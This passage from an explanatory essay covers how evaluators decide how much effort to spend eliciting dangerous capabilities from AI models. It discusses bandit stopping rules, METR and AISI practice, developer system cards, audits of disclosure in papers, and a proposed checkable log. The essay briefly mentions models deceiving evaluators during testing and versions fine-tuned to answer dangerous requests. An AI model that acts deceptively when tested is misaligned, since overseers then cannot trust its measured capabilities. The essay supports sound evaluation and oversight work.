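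A bandit rule would probably not have stopped here. The three changes added an average of 2.7 points each, so the elimination test would project a score of about 65 after ten more changes. The test could end work on scaffolding only if another family already scored above that projection, and none of METR's did.

If evaluators weigh gains against effort, their decision depends on how large a gain they need to justify another round of changes. An evaluator who needed 2 points would continue, and one who needed 3 would stop. But the range for the average gain runs from about zero to 5.5 points, so the data don't show whether it exceeds either threshold. Under a rule based on confidence, evaluators would run more tasks before deciding.

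The 26-point gain does not show that fine-tuning was the better use of effort either. OpenAI had trained the model for general use, with resources that METR could not count, so the comparison does not measure the gain per day of work.

METR concluded tentatively that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has competently fine-tuned the model. It still expected substantial room for improvement, and said its estimate might be too low because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which offered no reinforcement learning, and had not tried obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Training on demonstrations was therefore at least one arm that METR had yet to try.

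### Guidance from government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute published its elicitation protocol in July 2025, after working for two months to standardise experiments across its teams. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They record both positive and negative results so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments. A bandit rule also needs both, because poor scores inform its choices as much as good ones do.

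AISI's checklist also includes fixing egregious failures and exhausting the prompting techniques that could help. Its public summary does not define when a technique is exhausted. For independently generated prompts, evaluators could use the rule of 59, which at least fixes the number to try in advance. AISI describes the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates.

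The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science later gave more detailed guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to record what they changed at each step, why they changed it, how the results changed, and which settings they discarded.

It also recommends using two to five tasks for manual exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute numbers of tasks matter more. With METR's 195 tasks, the final set would contain 39 to 59. A score near 50% would then have a margin of error of roughly 13 to 16 points, so an evaluator with few tasks may want to keep a larger share for the final test.

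The network's advice on elicitation contains no stopping rule and does not say what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise. It concentrates on automated question-and-answer tests and leaves the special problems of agents to other documents. It describes preregistration as good practice, which means documenting and approving the planned experiments before work on the model begins. A team could add a stopping rule to the preregistered plan without changing the rest of the process.

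### Matching the effort of a likely misuser

The EU Code of Practice offers a different way to decide how much effort is enough. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers should match elicitation to both the capabilities of potential misusers and the way they expect people to use the model. They should also use methods that minimise deception by the model during testing. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is optional and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. The European Commission has been able to enforce that law since 2 August 2026.

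An evaluator who matches a misuser's resources has a fixed budget, such as the eight hours on one GPU allowed in the hacking experiment. The evaluator must still divide that budget among techniques, which is the problem fixed-budget bandit methods address.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. Each attacker implies a different budget, and the best family can depend on that budget. In the running example, someone who knew the table would choose prompting with 3 units and score 39, scaffolding with 5 units and score 47, or fine-tuning with 10 units and score 65. Since one score cannot represent all three attackers, the evaluator should report the best result at each budget.

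The estimate of the attacker's budget may be the weakest part of this approach. Attackers can copy a published scaffold and build on it, so they may need much less effort than the evaluator to reach the same score.

Developers could state in their safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing severe risks, how many working days and GPU-hours they assume a misuser has. These frameworks seldom contain commitments that outsiders can measure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions.

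The criteria cover risk management as a whole, so a low score does not prove that a company puts little effort into elicitation. But vague wording matters legally, because a promise of "appropriate" elicitation would be hard to break. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

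### What developers disclose

Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists what three companies had reported by November 2025, and all three have released newer models since.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Revised after studying failures, in tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons | Used "where relevant" | Used in weapons and hacking tests |
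| Scaffolding | Resets and automatic summaries in a hacking test | Used "where relevant" | Used in hacking, machine-learning and deception tests |
| Fine-tuning | Versions trained to answer dangerous requests | Versions trained to answer dangerous requests, among others | None listed |
| Attempts per task | 5 in a virology test | 12 in hacking tests | 10 to 50 in hacking tests |
| Reason for stopping | None listed | None listed | None listed |

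According to the comparison, OpenAI's system card does not specify which evaluations used which technique. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning were all tried on the same dangerous capability.

The numbers of attempts show how the companies ran the tests, but not how long anyone worked on the prompts, scaffolds or training beforehand, or how many versions they discarded. A model that gets 50 attempts with a poor scaffold may still have received very little elicitation.

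Google DeepMind's machine-learning tests show an allocation decision more clearly. The company used 43 runs of 45 minutes in one arrangement and 16 runs of two hours in another. Both total about 32 hours, so the choice is between many short attempts and fewer long ones. Hyperband similarly compares several starting numbers of configurations.

### What academic studies disclose

Academic studies of language models usually disclose even less. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers in *Frontier Lag* and could analyse the full text of 4,766. The papers tested models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. Among the papers where each setting applied, 71.9% reported the prompting strategy, 21.2% whether the model's reasoning mode was on, and 5.6% whether the model had tools.

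Of 3,052 papers, 36 (about 1.2%) reported every setting that applied to them. The share rose from 0.6% among papers published in 2023 to 3% among those published in the first months of 2026. None of the 705 education papers reported every applicable setting.

A language model extracted these figures, so some entries will be wrong, and some authors may not have mentioned tools because they used none. Even so, a reader of most of these papers cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model or its setup. The six settings that Gringras and Salahshoor checked do not include fine-tuning, the number of versions tried or the reason for stopping, so even a paper that reported all six might not show whether its authors had tried enough.

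Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such omissions could add up. If nine settings each independently reduced performance by 5%, 63% of the original performance would remain. If each reduced it by 10%, 39% would remain. In a second example, nine successive downgrades lower a published score on a software benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%. The final figure is a rough illustration, because only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on the benchmark. Those three also switch to an older model, so they do not isolate the effect of elicitation.

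### A log that an outsider could check

No published evaluation appears to divide its effort among the three families by a bandit rule, but someone may have tried one privately, since much of this work stays inside companies and institutes. For an outsider to check such a rule, the team would need to keep a log with roughly these entries.

| When | Entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
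| Before work starts | Every arm, and the reason for leaving out any family | Whether the team overlooked a family or excluded it on purpose |
| Before work starts | The rule, its settings, the budget and the definition of one unit | Whether the team changed the rule after seeing scores |
| After each unit | The arm, and the versions of the prompt, scaffold and weights | Whether a gain came from that arm or from work on another |
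| After each unit | Staff hours, computing time and tokens | Whether each family received the effort that the team claims |
| After each unit | The result on every development task, including those of discarded versions | Whether the rule's calculations are correct and how noisy the scores are |
| After each unit | The arm that the rule recommended next and the arm that the team chose | Where the team overrode the rule, and why |
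| After each unit | Transcripts and causes of failed attempts | Whether a flat score came from an easily fixed problem |
| Once per family | The date of the first working version | Whether the rule dropped the family during its set-up |
| At the end | The condition that ended the search, and the test score | Whether the team stopped when the rule said so, and how far selection inflated the development score |

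A rule that makes random draws, such as Thompson sampling, also needs a record of those draws. Otherwise a team could redraw until it got the arm it preferred.

Much of this is already standard advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for the reason for each change and its effect, the discarded settings, full transcripts, and labels that separate development runs from final ones. The main additions would be the effort spent on each family, the rule's recommendations and the reason for stopping. In a project of 30 units, this would add a few lines per unit.

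Suppose the evaluator in the running example reports a score of 54 and states that the team tried all three families. The log shows that fine-tuning received two units and scored 10 both times, and that the team never got a working version. The outsider can confirm that the team applied the elimination test correctly, but also that the test could not fairly assess fine-tuning without a working version.

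The log doesn't record what a dropped family would have scored with more work. A team could check by reserving a few units to continue one dropped family, but the check has to be long enough. One more unit would have raised fine-tuning's score only from 10 to 11, while three would have raised it to 30.

Publishing the whole log would be unsafe, because transcripts of successful attacks and the prompts behind them could help someone misuse the model. The team could publish the scores, the effort spent and the stopping condition, and let a trusted reviewer read the rest, much as METR proposed for failed runs. Few companies have committed to such independent checks, even internally. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors.
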